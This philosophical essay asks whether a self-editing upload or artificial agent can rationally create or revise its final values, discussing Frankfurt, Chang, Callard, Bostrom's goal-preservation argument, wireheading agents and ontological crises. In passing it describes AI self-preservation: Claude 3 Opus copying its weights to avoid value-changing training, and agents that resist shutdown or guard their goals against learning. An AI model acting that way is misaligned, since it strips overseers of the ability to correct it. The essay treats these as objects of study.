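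Frankfurt's account also needs some limit on how an agent may come to care about something. Otherwise, an upload that was brainwashed and grateful for it would satisfy his conditions, as would one that had installed in itself both a new concern and a wholehearted endorsement of it.

### Chang on commitment

The American philosopher Ruth Chang tried to give the will a role without making every value depend on it. In "Commitments, Reasons, and the Will" (2013), she distinguished "given" reasons, which don't come from the will, from reasons that people create by committing themselves. Given reasons sometimes don't settle a choice. Someone deciding between careers in law and philosophy may find neither better, yet the two need not be equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par".

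Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to pursue one of them by committing to it. Someone who commits to philosophy gains a reason to turn down a job in law, whereas a shopper who merely picks a can of soup gains no new reason to keep that can. But commitment cannot override given reasons, so nobody could make torture right by committing to it.

Chang does not dispute Strawson's claim that a reasoned choice needs something to start from. A person choosing between law and philosophy needs given reasons to see that both are worth pursuing and that neither is better. But she denies that once those reasons run out, the person can only pick arbitrarily. Still, nothing favoured philosophy when the person committed to it, so the commitment differs from a pick only in what follows. This seems acceptable when both careers are worthwhile, but it would not help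 the upload choose from its menu unless it already had grounds for thinking that making paperclips was on a par with relieving suffering.

A self-editing agent could also abuse the arrangement if its given reasons depended on what it cared about. Suppose the upload finds its promise to preserve its friend's letters inconvenient. It could weaken its concern for the promise until keeping it was on a par with using the storage for something else, and then commit itself to the other use. To rule this out, there must be at least some given reasons that the agent cannot change by editing itself. Its commitments must also last. If the upload could delete a commitment as easily as it made one, Taylor's objection to Sartre would apply again, because the upload could cancel any claim on it.

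### Callard on aspiration

Agnes Callard addressed the regress in *Aspiration* (2018). She describes aspirants, people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. For example, a student signs up for a class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is so good about a symphony, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through it. Chocolate would be a poor explanation of why she listens, but she can't yet give the one an experienced listener would. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which draws on something she already cares about but also points ahead to a value she knows she hasn't understood.

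An ambitious person, in Callard's sense, already understands the success they are after, such as winning a competition, while an aspirant expects her idea of the goal to improve as she gets closer to it. Self-creation seemed impossible because a new value had to either follow from the agent's old values, and so not really be new, or be arbitrary. Callard answers this by giving the future self authority over the present one. The aspirant regards her present values as deficient and tries to live up to a standard she can only partly see, rather than judging her future self by her present values.

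Taylor had described a similar case, in which a man ashamed of overeating thinks of his struggle as a matter of dignity until someone persuades him that only his cholesterol and future enjoyment are at stake. The struggle then changes, because wanting self-respect is a different motive from wanting better health. Taylor thought such descriptions help shape the motives they describe but can still be mistaken. People who question their most basic values have no fixed standard, but they do have an unclear sense of what is important. They are like a philosopher who starts with a badly formed question and improves it while trying to answer it.

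This undermines the assumption in step 4 that an agent must fully possess its principles before it can make a reasoned choice. But ultimate responsibility is still impossible, because the student did not choose to be someone who might be drawn to music, and may have become that person by growing up in a house with a piano.

Aspiration also seems to require something that the aspirant can come to understand better. A recruit to a violent cult might think his first misgivings showed a lack of understanding, and later feel that he had overcome them. A realist can say that the music student is learning about something good and the recruit is not. An anti-realist would have to explain the difference another way, just as Carlsmith needed some way to tell whether galaxy Joe had gained an insight or gone wrong.

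The upload might have no need to aspire to a love of music, because it could install one in a second. It would then enjoy symphonies as much as someone who had listened for ten years, but it would have little reason to think it had discovered anything in them, since the same procedure could have made it love the noise of a drill. A being with this power can aspire only if it refrains from installing the result. The upload would do better to improve its hearing and its memory for long passages and then listen, without directly changing what it likes.

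### An artificial agent that forms its own morality

Some designers of artificial agents want one that could work out its own morality instead of following a code. In one proposed design, such a "free agent" is free in its thinking, even though it might be a chatbot that can only answer yes or no. It has a model of the world, which records which actions lead from one state to another, and an evaluation, which gives each state a number. It tends to move towards states with higher numbers. It also has a workspace for mental actions such as retrieving, comparing and combining information. Designers set the first evaluation, but the agent can later change it by reasoning.

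Suppose an agent initially assigns a value of 0.9 to having free storage and 0.2 to having kept a promise. After reading and thinking about ethics, it comes to believe that promises matter more than storage. A built-in mechanism compares the agent's conduct with its beliefs about value and finds a conflict. The mechanism raises the value of having kept a promise to 0.95, and from then on the agent preserves the letters it promised to keep.

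No designer told the agent that promises matter so much, but the design already contained several standards. The initial evaluation determined what the agent pursued early on, and so what it experienced. The agent learned to reason because reasoning brought rewards, so the rewards helped determine which habits of thought survived. The mechanism that changed the numbers is built on the principle that agents should act on their beliefs about value, which is hard to object to but which the agent did not invent. Giving numbers to states of the world also favours the view that only outcomes matter, unless designers include facts about the agent's own acts in the description of a state.

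Like Nietzsche's creators, a posthuman agent revises values it already has rather than choosing them from nothing. It can still own its values, as people own theirs.

This is easier to see in a version for language models. Designers tell a model what objective they used to train it and ask what objective would produce a model whose outputs were more moral. They train a new model on the objective it proposes, then repeat. The word "moral" guides every round, and the first model learned its meaning from human writing. The word might work like the music student's first vague idea of good music, which lets her look for something she cannot yet describe. But the designers supplied the word, and they could have asked for a more profitable model instead.

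## Would a rational agent ever change its own final values?

An agent that judges possible new values by its present ones may always prefer the present ones. If the upload cares above all about relieving suffering, it has a strong reason to refuse any change that would make it care less, because more creatures would then suffer. Many writers on artificial intelligence have concluded that a rational agent would never change its final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) named their reasoning the finality argument and tried to refute it.

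### The finality argument

Suppose an agent has a goal, U, that scores each possible future by the number of paperclips in it. The agent could rewrite itself to have a different goal, U′, that scores futures by the number of staples. It expects these results:

| | Paperclips (score by U) | Staples (score by U′) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep U | 1,000 | 0 |
| Switch to U′ | 20 | 1,000 |

The agent has to compare the two futures by its current measure, U. Switching loses 980 by U and gains 1,000 by U′, but the agent does not yet care about staples. It knows it would be glad of the switch afterwards, but its gladness would not produce any more paperclips.

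Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used this reasoning to explain why agents with very different final goals would all try to preserve them. He excluded subgoals, which an agent should change whenever it finds a better plan. He also thought that preserving its goals could matter more to a program than preserving itself. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would rather be deleted and replaced by an exact copy than survive with the goal of making staples, because the copy would go on making paperclips.

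The paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that dropping a goal is irrational. Means-end rationality only requires agents to pursue the goals they have. An agent can do everything a goal requires until it drops that goal, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own, so it never neglects a goal it has. The forum post *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* notes that defenders of Bostrom's thesis cannot rely on the objection that it is wrong to turn oneself into something that will act wrongly, because the thesis does not assume moral realism.

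The timing argument seems right about goals that fade without any decision, as a child's ambition to be an astronaut may. It is less convincing when an agent deliberately rewrites itself, because U is still the agent's goal when it gives the command, and it is choosing 20 paperclips when it could have 1,000.

### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the finality argument into a mathematical model. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function here gives each course of events a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up its scores over all future steps, with less weight for later ones. The model covers three kinds of agent:

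- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and takes into account that its modified self will choose its later actions.

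In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, it can give itself a utility function that scores every situation as 1. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before, so that a constant score of *r* per step adds up to *r*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*r*. Suppose also that playing well earns an average of 0.5 per step. After the command, the agent would have no reason to play well, and its careless moves would earn only 0.1 by the original function. The three agents would then compare these totals:

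| Agent | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it types the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved that these results are general. A hedonistic agent can always do best by giving itself a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself and may therefore damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave it acting equally well as measured by its original utility function, such as making its code run faster. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent modifies itself only if it expects a definite gain, but Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent is safe even if it chooses arbitrarily between equally good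 options.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" admits that its theorem, that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, is nearly tautological. The theorem is still useful because it identifies two assumptions of the finality argument, that the agent foresees how a change would affect its later conduct and that it judges that conduct by its current goal. An intelligent agent need not work this way.

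The hedonistic agent keeps the same final goal throughout, though it might seem to be a rational agent that changes it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, considered a similar agent, which tampers with an internal meter that records its progress. They thought that people had misidentified this agent's goal, which was always to have a high number on the meter. Likewise, the hedonistic chess player valued winning only as a means to being satisfied, and it still values being satisfied after the change. An upload that accepted any change it would later be grateful for would be reasoning in the same way.

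The theorem about realistic agents also assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem fails for agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have an inaccurate model of the world or give the wrong weight to the future. Such an agent's performance can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. If each modification preserved 95 per cent of its performance, fifty modifications would leave about 8 per cent. An agent that began with its designers' values could gradually lose them too. Real agents may therefore change their goals often, but these changes are mistakes that the agents would have prevented if they could.

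### When giving up a goal serves it

An agent can sometimes achieve its current goal better by changing that goal. Suppose programmers will switch off a paperclip maximiser after it makes 10 paperclips unless it also comes to care about what they want. If it visibly adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, it expects to make 400. Judged by its original goal, the change gains 390 paperclips.

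Bostrom listed four kinds of reason for an agent to change its final goals:

- *Social signalling.* Others may refuse to deal with an agent unless they can see that it values keeping its word.
- *Social preferences.* Others may care what the agent values, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* It may have the final goal of becoming an agent that is moved by compassion, for example.
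- *Storage costs.* It may discard a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever use. The upload could delete the woman's elaborate preferences among wines, since it will never drink any.

Miller and colleagues developed the social reasons in a story about a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser first considers promising to look after its programmers, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would know this. It therefore changes its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole and makes its code easier to read, so that people can see the change is real. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches its memory for a hidden program that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal.

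Their game with a character called Alice shows why a promise is not enough. Suppose the machine gains 10 units if Alice is nice to it and 2 if she is mean, and it promises her a reward for being nice that would reduce its gain by 3. If she is nice, it gets 10 by breaking its word and 7 by keeping it. Alice foresees that it will break its word, so she is mean and it gets only 2. Now suppose it visibly changes its values to include a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise. Breaking its word would then be worth 5 and keeping it 7, so Alice can trust it. It gets 7 instead of 2, even by its old values.

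According to Miller and colleagues, most changes of this kind meet three conditions. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treated it, so it would keep its goal. Among many equally powerful rivals, each machine might give up nearly all of its original goal to gain the others' trust, and all of them might end up with almost the same utility function. The upload has no such reason to change because it deals with nobody, but it would have one if it met agents it had to bargain with.

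These cases refute the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal. But in nearly all of them the agent changes because the old goal favours the change, so they do not show how a paperclip maximiser could discover that paperclips are not worth making. Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate comes closer, because it seeks a value it lacks, as people do in aspiration. He gave the example of someone who decides to have a child. She may not care much about the future child, or even like children, but predicts that she will come to love it for its own sake. He suggested that she might already value becoming a person who cares about someone in this way, or might want experiences that only a parent can have.

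### What counts as a paperclip?

Totschnig's main objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. An agent understands its goal through its concepts, which may change as it learns. He imagines someone today receiving an old instruction that mentions phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released by burning. They could take the instruction literally and conclude that it can't be carried out, or ask what its writers would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

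Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, had raised the same problem about paperclips. He asked whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. More importantly, he asked whether something is still a paperclip once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use a clip, into "paperclips". If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a maximiser that destroyed all paper would have defeated its own purpose.

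This could make the machine much less dangerous, but only if the designers left the question open. Petersen accepted that they might instead specify an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes without mentioning use, and that people would then still be in serious trouble. Totschnig thought Petersen conceded too much, because every technical term depends on other terms and ultimately on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, mentions light, a vacuum and a second.

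Any definition could be revised, but small revisions may not matter. When scientists redefined the metre in terms of the speed of light, people could keep using their old rulers. A machine that improved its definition of a metre in the same way would make almost identical objects and have no new reason to spare any paper.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Sometimes, however, an agent discovers that its goal refers to something that does not exist in the form it assumed. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs a new way to work out which situations satisfy its goal. He called this an ontological crisis, because an agent's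 ontology is its account of what exists.

De Blanc's method matches each state in the new model with the states in the old model that it most resembles. The match can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to one old state with a probability of 0.7 and to another with a probability of 0.3. The agent then gives the new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If *s* is a new state and *o* ranges over the old ones, the formula is:

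U_new(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

To find the probabilities, a computer searches for translations in both directions with which each model simulates the other as closely as possible. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as making the prediction in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

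De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched the squares as follows, with the probabilities rounded:

| New square | Old square it matches | Utility |
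|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still stand at the right end, which seems correct. But de Blanc mentioned that it could also stand one step short of the end. If the agent had wanted to be at the end of the corridor, it should go to square 5, but if it had wanted to be three steps from the left wall, it should go to square 4. These were the same square in the old corridor, so we can't tell from its old utility function which description mattered.

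The middle square raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent had instead valued old square 3 at 10 and every other square at 0. The method would then assign 10 to new square 4 and about 5 to new square 3, the middle square. But new square 3 should get 0 if the agent liked the old square because it was next to the right end, and 10 if the agent liked it because it was two steps from the left end. A computer can find the translation that best preserves the agent's predictions, but someone still has to judge which similarities matter to the goal.

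The upload faces a much harder case. The woman wanted to go on living, and she assumed that after any event she would be either alive or dead. The upload knows that it could run two copies of itself and delete one. Deleting a copy resembles survival in some ways and death in others, like the square in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc's method might count it as half a death, but that would be a poor way to find out whether it is bad. The upload would need to ask why the woman cared about survival, for instance whether she wanted her projects or her experiences to continue. If she had never considered the difference, there might be no answer, and the upload would have to decide how to extend the value.

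### Can an agent find out that its final goal is not worth having?

Totschnig thought that learning could change both how an agent interprets its goal and whether it regards the goal as valid. An agent with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. On his account, a goal is valid only because it serves some value. If an agent given the goal of making paperclips could find no value that they served, it would stop making them. He expected this to happen whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. He concluded that people need not fear a general intelligence that pursues paperclips forever, but also cannot control one by giving it a goal they like.

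The account fits subgoals better than final goals, which by definition serve nothing further. Petersen described the difficulty as a dilemma, which he named after David Hume. If the agent changes its final goal because the goal fails some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has not learned anything. Totschnig could reply that the agent would lose interest in a goal it recognised as groundless. But people who conclude that nothing justifies their love for their children do not usually stop loving them, and a machine might likewise keep its goal.

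Petersen tried to explain how a rational agent could change its final values by appealing to specificationism, the view that practical reasoning partly consists in making vague aims more definite. Happiness, for example, is so vague an aim that working out what it consists in is hard to separate from working out how to get it. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, it is hard to say whether he has only found a better means to the happiness he always wanted or has also made that aim more definite. Petersen thought an agent could work out both its aims and how to achieve them by making its beliefs and aims fit together. This coherence gives the agent a standard of success without being a further goal.

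Petersen then tried to derive ethics from this. He argued that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its later selves. Since a program can copy and alter itself, it will find no sharp line between a later self and a descendant, or between an earlier self and the people who designed it. In working out what its goal means, it would therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and eventually what everyone else wants. He gave this story only about a 30 per cent chance of holding for superintelligences in general.

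The step from recognising a connection with other agents to sharing their aims is doubtful. The upload can trace its existence to investors who wanted a profit and still, without incoherence, not care whether they made one. Coherence better explains how an agent can improve an aim it already has but understands poorly.

### Agents that do not simply maximise

The computer scientist Louise Dennis rejected the finality argument for different reasons in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). Dennis pointed out that a maximiser chooses what its model of the world predicts will be best. A perfect model would have to be as complex as the world itself, so no agent can have one, and so an agent that never knowingly changed its goal could still change it by mistake.

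She also doubted that any real agent would be a pure maximiser. It might accept a good enough option because it had too little time to compare them all, or prefer a safe option to a riskier one with a higher expected score. Other artificial agents treat a goal as a state to bring about, such as having *enough* paperclips. These agents could change their goals deliberately. Suppose an agent is satisfied with any plan that yields at least 900 paperclips. If keeping U would yield 1,000 paperclips and switching would yield 950 and many staples, it could switch without any failure of reasoning. But it would have no particular reason to do so unless it cared about something besides paperclips.

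Dennis disagreed with Totschnig's claim that a fully autonomous agent must be able to change its final goal. She imagined an agent with the fixed aim of serving humanity that makes paperclips until it judges there are enough, then turns to something more useful. Many people would call such a flexible agent fully autonomous. She also saw no reason why people could not impose fixed values on an autonomous agent, if they managed to state those values accurately. Totschnig's agent would discover its values for itself, so its makers could not guarantee what those values would be.

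### Changing a value and learning what it requires

Dennis's example shows that an agent can change almost everything it does without changing its final value. The same is true of an agent whose final value is to do what is right but who does not yet know what that is. Bostrom drew the same distinction when he noted that people want their *beliefs* about their values to change as they learn more about themselves, which is different from wanting the values to change.

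The upload's promise to preserve its dead friend's letters illustrates the difference. Suppose the upload thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it ought to keep the promise and a 40 per cent chance that it ought to use the storage to help someone else. Doing the right thing scores 10 and the wrong thing 0. If it keeps the promise without further thought, it can expect a score of 6. If it first studies the question and is sure to find the right answer, it can expect 10. Its final value therefore gives it a strong reason to study the question, even though it may end up breaking the promise.

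Now suppose its only final value is to keep its promises, and it expects the same study to have a 40 per cent chance of making it stop caring about them. By its present measure, studying is worth 6 and refusing is worth 10, so it should refuse. Everitt and colleagues noted that this matters to designers of artificial agents, because a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns values will want to make itself unable to learn. Designers can avoid this by giving the agent a single lasting aim that it is uncertain how to fulfil.

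This works only if something other than the agent's future opinion settles what "right" means. If the upload meant "whatever I come to call right", it could succeed by calling everything right, just as the hedonistic chess player succeeds by being pleased with every position. A realist can appeal to moral facts, and an idealising subjectivist to the result of ideal reflection. But if reflecting in different orders leads to different results, "what I would value on reflection" may not name one thing for the upload to learn. It might then have to decide what its value requires, as it did with survival and copying.

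An agent that cared *only* about doing what is right might also seem to lack something. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about honesty, or about their friends and children, and that caring about these only because doing so is right is a kind of fetish. The upload can avoid this by caring about its friend's letters for her sake while also wanting to know whether it is making a mistake. It then has at least two final values, and they may conflict.

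### An experiment with coding agents

Language models provide some evidence about how agents behave when they can revise what they are told to value. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave short statements of values to a Claude model that repeatedly improved a computer program. Four of the statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For openness, for example, the agent read that it should prefer bold changes to safe small ones, and for conservation, that it should reuse proven approaches. For comparison, some agents read a sentence saying they had no values, and others read irrelevant text of about the same length (a placebo).

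Each run had fifteen sessions of up to thirty minutes. The agent kept its code and notes from one session to the next but had no other memory. In the main experiment, which used six tasks, the researchers restored the original values before every session. In a further experiment, they let the agent edit its values and carry the edits forward, though it could not change its safety rules. This experiment used a single programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, with ten runs for each statement. The average final scores on test data that the agent had not seen were:

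| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent could revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst averages fell from 60,383 to 20,391. Openness got worse by about 2.6 per cent and conservation improved by about 4.9 per cent, while the other changes were small enough to be due to chance. Even these two changes are modest evidence, because Liang and colleagues made six comparisons. A strict correction for this would require a *p*-value below about 0.008, and theirs were 0.009 for openness and 0.045 for conservation. In a preliminary reading, they found that most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task and several times longer.

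The agents rewrote the statements they started with, but these were closer to advice about how to program than to final values, and the agents could test each new version of their program against a practice score. An agent that wants a high score has good reason to rewrite unhelpful advice, just as a paperclip maximiser has good reason to change its subgoals. The openness agents, however, did worse after revising their values, so they were not simply finding better means to a high score. The model's usual tendencies may have gradually displaced the instructions, which would also explain why the scores moved closer together. The convergence is therefore not evidence that the agents discovered which values were best.

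Values from training may be more stable than values from a text file. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, for example, Claude 3 Opus often took the chance to copy its weights when new training might change its values. The two experiments suggest that a model can protect some of its values and readily rewrite others. The finality argument treats everything an agent values as one goal, so a designer cannot deduce from it alone which values a model will keep.

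### Agents without one fixed goal

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about instrumental convergence. An action that helps an agent achieve one of its final goals, such as surviving, does not necessarily help it achieve the whole set, because it may hinder the others. Similarly, keeping a final goal usually helps the agent achieve that goal but may hinder its others.

Suppose the upload has inherited the woman's grudge against a rival's family and is considering deleting it. Deletion scores -10 by the grudge itself, +6 by the upload's concern for suffering, and +2 by its love of knowledge, because it would have more time to study. If the upload gives the three values equal weight, the total is -2 and it should keep the grudge. If it gives concern for suffering double weight, the total is +4 and it should delete the grudge.

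An upload that gives its values fixed weights has in effect a single utility function, and the finality argument applies to that function as a whole. It might still delete the grudge, but it would have no reason to change the weights. If the weights are not settled, the upload cannot decide what to do just by judging every change by its present goal. It has to work out how much each value matters, and it may come to care less about one value for reasons based on the others.

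Totschnig reports that defenders of the finality argument regard changing one's final goals as a defect. They say that people do so only because evolution gave them messy, inconsistent minds, and that a well-designed agent would have one clear goal from the start. The upload has a copy of such a messy mind, so the argument does not yet apply to it. Bostrom noted that people sometimes want to make their goals more consistent, and the upload could go further by replacing its values with a single utility function. But if that function omitted something important, the upload would then have a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from restoring it. The upload therefore has good reason not to rush this change while it still has several values that can count against one another.

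## Does it make sense to want or choose a kind of being?

An agent that can rewrite its values may wonder which values it would like to have. The historian Yuval Noah Harari ended *Sapiens* (2014) by arguing that, since people might soon be able to engineer their own desires, they should ask "What do we want to want?" and not just what they want to become.

People often answer modest versions of this question, though it can look like a trick because an agent has to answer it using the wants it already has. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man called Giang who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time. Giang would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that spending time with her would gradually change him in this way. He can judge this change sensibly because most of what he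 cares about would stay the same.

Harari's question is harder for an agent that could change nearly everything about itself at once. Suppose the upload has designed a mind that thinks without language and would have interests the upload cannot describe. It could turn itself into this mind, or build the mind as a separate being. It could also do neither and just ask whether such a mind would be better than its own. These possibilities involve different attitudes, and each takes different things for granted:

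| Attitude | What it assumes about identity | Who could benefit | What standard it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to become a kind of being | The agent would survive the change | The agent | One by which the agent's own life could go better |
| Wanting a kind of being to exist | Nothing, since the agent need not turn into it | The new being, others or nobody | Any value the agent holds |
| Judging one kind better than another | Nothing | Nobody in particular | One that applies to both kinds |

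People can have one of these attitudes without the others. Someone may be glad that there are whales, for example, without wanting to be a whale or thinking that whales are better than people.

### Becoming another kind of being

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom argued that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people alive now. He argued for these claims separately because a good life is not necessarily good for a particular person to acquire. He imagined a man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. If someone gradually replaced Bloggs's memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, Bloggs might cease to exist, in which case he would not have gained a better life.

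Bostrom thought a person could become posthuman without disappearing in this way. She could acquire new abilities gradually, choose each step freely, and keep her memories and many of her desires and relationships. He compared this to growing up. An adult differs enormously from the infant she once was, but nobody thinks growing up is bad for infants. If people normally matured into posthumans, he argued, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

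One difference is that an infant has no commitments that growing up could make it abandon. Adults have commitments that they could abandon by becoming posthuman, as Bostrom recognised. If Bloggs is devoted to his wife and she strongly wants him to remain human, becoming posthuman might be bad for him overall. Bostrom distinguished such commitments from needs that matter only while someone has them. People need sleep, but that is no reason to refuse to become beings that don't. The upload's promise to preserve its friend's letters is like Bloggs's commitment, because it is a reason not to become a mind that would throw the letters away.

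Bostrom also considered the objection that what is good for a creature depends on its kind. A clover would not be better off as a rhododendron, so perhaps a human would not be better off as a posthuman. He answered that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend partly on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions. This seems right, and an agent that no longer judges itself by its kind can accept it. But Bostrom assumed that posthumans would live in a society of their own, with equals to talk to and opportunities suited to their abilities. The upload has no such society, so his argument gives it less reason to change.

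### Wanting goods one cannot yet appreciate

Bostrom based his case for becoming posthuman on what people already want. In one survey he cited, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent thought living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress. He suspected that people answered the first question with the attitude their culture approves of and treated the second more like a practical choice.

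He also argued that people who have a good usually judge its value better than people who lack it. Most 90-year-olds in reasonable health want to go on living, and gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve their musical ability as people with no ear for music. If greater ability is worth having throughout the human range, it would be odd if that stopped being true exactly where the range ends.

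Some posthuman goods may be impossible for human beings to imagine. Bostrom compared people to children who cannot understand why adults fuss over romantic love. He used Lewis's dispositional theory to explain how such goods could already matter to people. Roughly, the theory holds that something is a value for someone if they would want to want it once they were thinking clearly and fully acquainted with it. This comes close to answering Harari's question because, on this theory, people should want whatever they would want to want under those conditions. Their present dispositions could then give them a reason to seek something they cannot yet appreciate.

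Bostrom did not think this proved that becoming posthuman would be good, because even the best available judges are not perfectly informed or rational. He noted that very old people might want another year partly because they irrationally fear death. People with great musical ability might also have acquired it because they were already unusually keen on music, which would make their enthusiasm weaker evidence that more ability is worth having.

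The philosopher Nicholas Agar thought Bostrom was asking people to take too much on trust. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, reports that Agar compared Bostrom to a home buyer ready to "purchase sight unseen". Agar also suggested that posthumans with a keen sense of smell might enjoy the scent of dog excrement, which would give parents little reason to alter their children to enjoy it too.

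In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom, 2007), Bostrom agreed that people should not simply defer to posthumans, who might be very intelligent but morally corrupt. He claimed that people who examined their own values would find some that they could fully realise only with posthuman capacities. For example, avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy. He wrote that life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years if people eliminated all lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed the same.

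This is a good reply for health, because someone who hopes to avoid cancer already understands what she is hoping for. It doesn't help with emotions that no human has felt. People may have hidden dispositions to value such emotions, but until they know which ones, they cannot use those dispositions to choose between strange minds. Bostrom's argument therefore gives people better reasons to want more of the goods they know than to want whatever an unfamiliar mind would enjoy.

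### Local values and an unknown future

Agar accepts enhancements that keep people within or close to the present human range and rejects those that would take them far beyond it, as Blackford explains in *Destiny and Desire* (2021). For example, Agar would oppose giving people lives dramatically longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

According to Hughes, Agar distinguishes universal values from local ones. Respect for other persons is universal and compulsory, and posthumans would be entitled to it. Valuing humanness is local and optional, and it gives people's lives meaning. A person can therefore prefer to stay human without claiming that human life is objectively better, just as someone can love their home town without thinking it the best in the world. Williams's "The Human Prejudice" similarly defends loyalty to human beings without claiming that they have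 cosmic importance.

This is a good reason only for an agent that has the attachment, and the upload may feel no more loyalty to humanity than to the laboratory that scanned the woman. Local values also don't settle which changes an agent may make to itself, such as removing all its fellow-feeling for other persons. Hughes was happy for people to find their own local values, human or not, but he asked whether posthumans could acceptably make that change.

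Vaccari makes a more sweeping objection, arguing that posthumanity is too indeterminate to give anyone a reason for pursuing it. It would result from countless decisions by people with different values, and those values would change along the way. Someone who agreed to it would not know what they were agreeing to, and "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". Vaccari thinks this objection counts equally against people who oppose enhancement because they expect posthumanity to be appalling.

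He adds that greater capacities need not make anyone's life better. Parents might give their child a genius for mathematics, but the child might prefer drinking beer and watching soap operas. He also borrows an example from Allen Buchanan and colleagues, in which a woman named Cynthia uses her remarkable empathy to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable pensioners. Vaccari concludes that people should judge enhancements case by case, without appealing to posthumanity.

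An unknown can sometimes be a reason to act. A person can have good reason to open a letter because they don't know what is in it. Bostrom similarly imagined a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. If they learn that a vast landscape lies beyond the mountains, they can reasonably expect to find something valuable there.

But the tribe would probably also find new dangers, and knowing that the landscape is large does not help it choose a direction. Vaccari similarly argues that gills, wings and eyes that saw the whole electromagnetic spectrum would all extend the range of possible experience, and that Bostrom's appeal to unexplored possibilities gives no reason to prefer one to another. The tribe's explorers will at least still need food and water, and can judge what they find by those needs. An agent that explores by altering its own mind might end up with different needs, or not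 want to change back.

Vaccari's objection is therefore strong against posthumanity as a general goal but weaker against a change that an agent can describe, such as a memory that no longer fades. The upload can say what it wants from a better memory and why, even if it cannot foresee all the consequences.

### Transformative choice and opting

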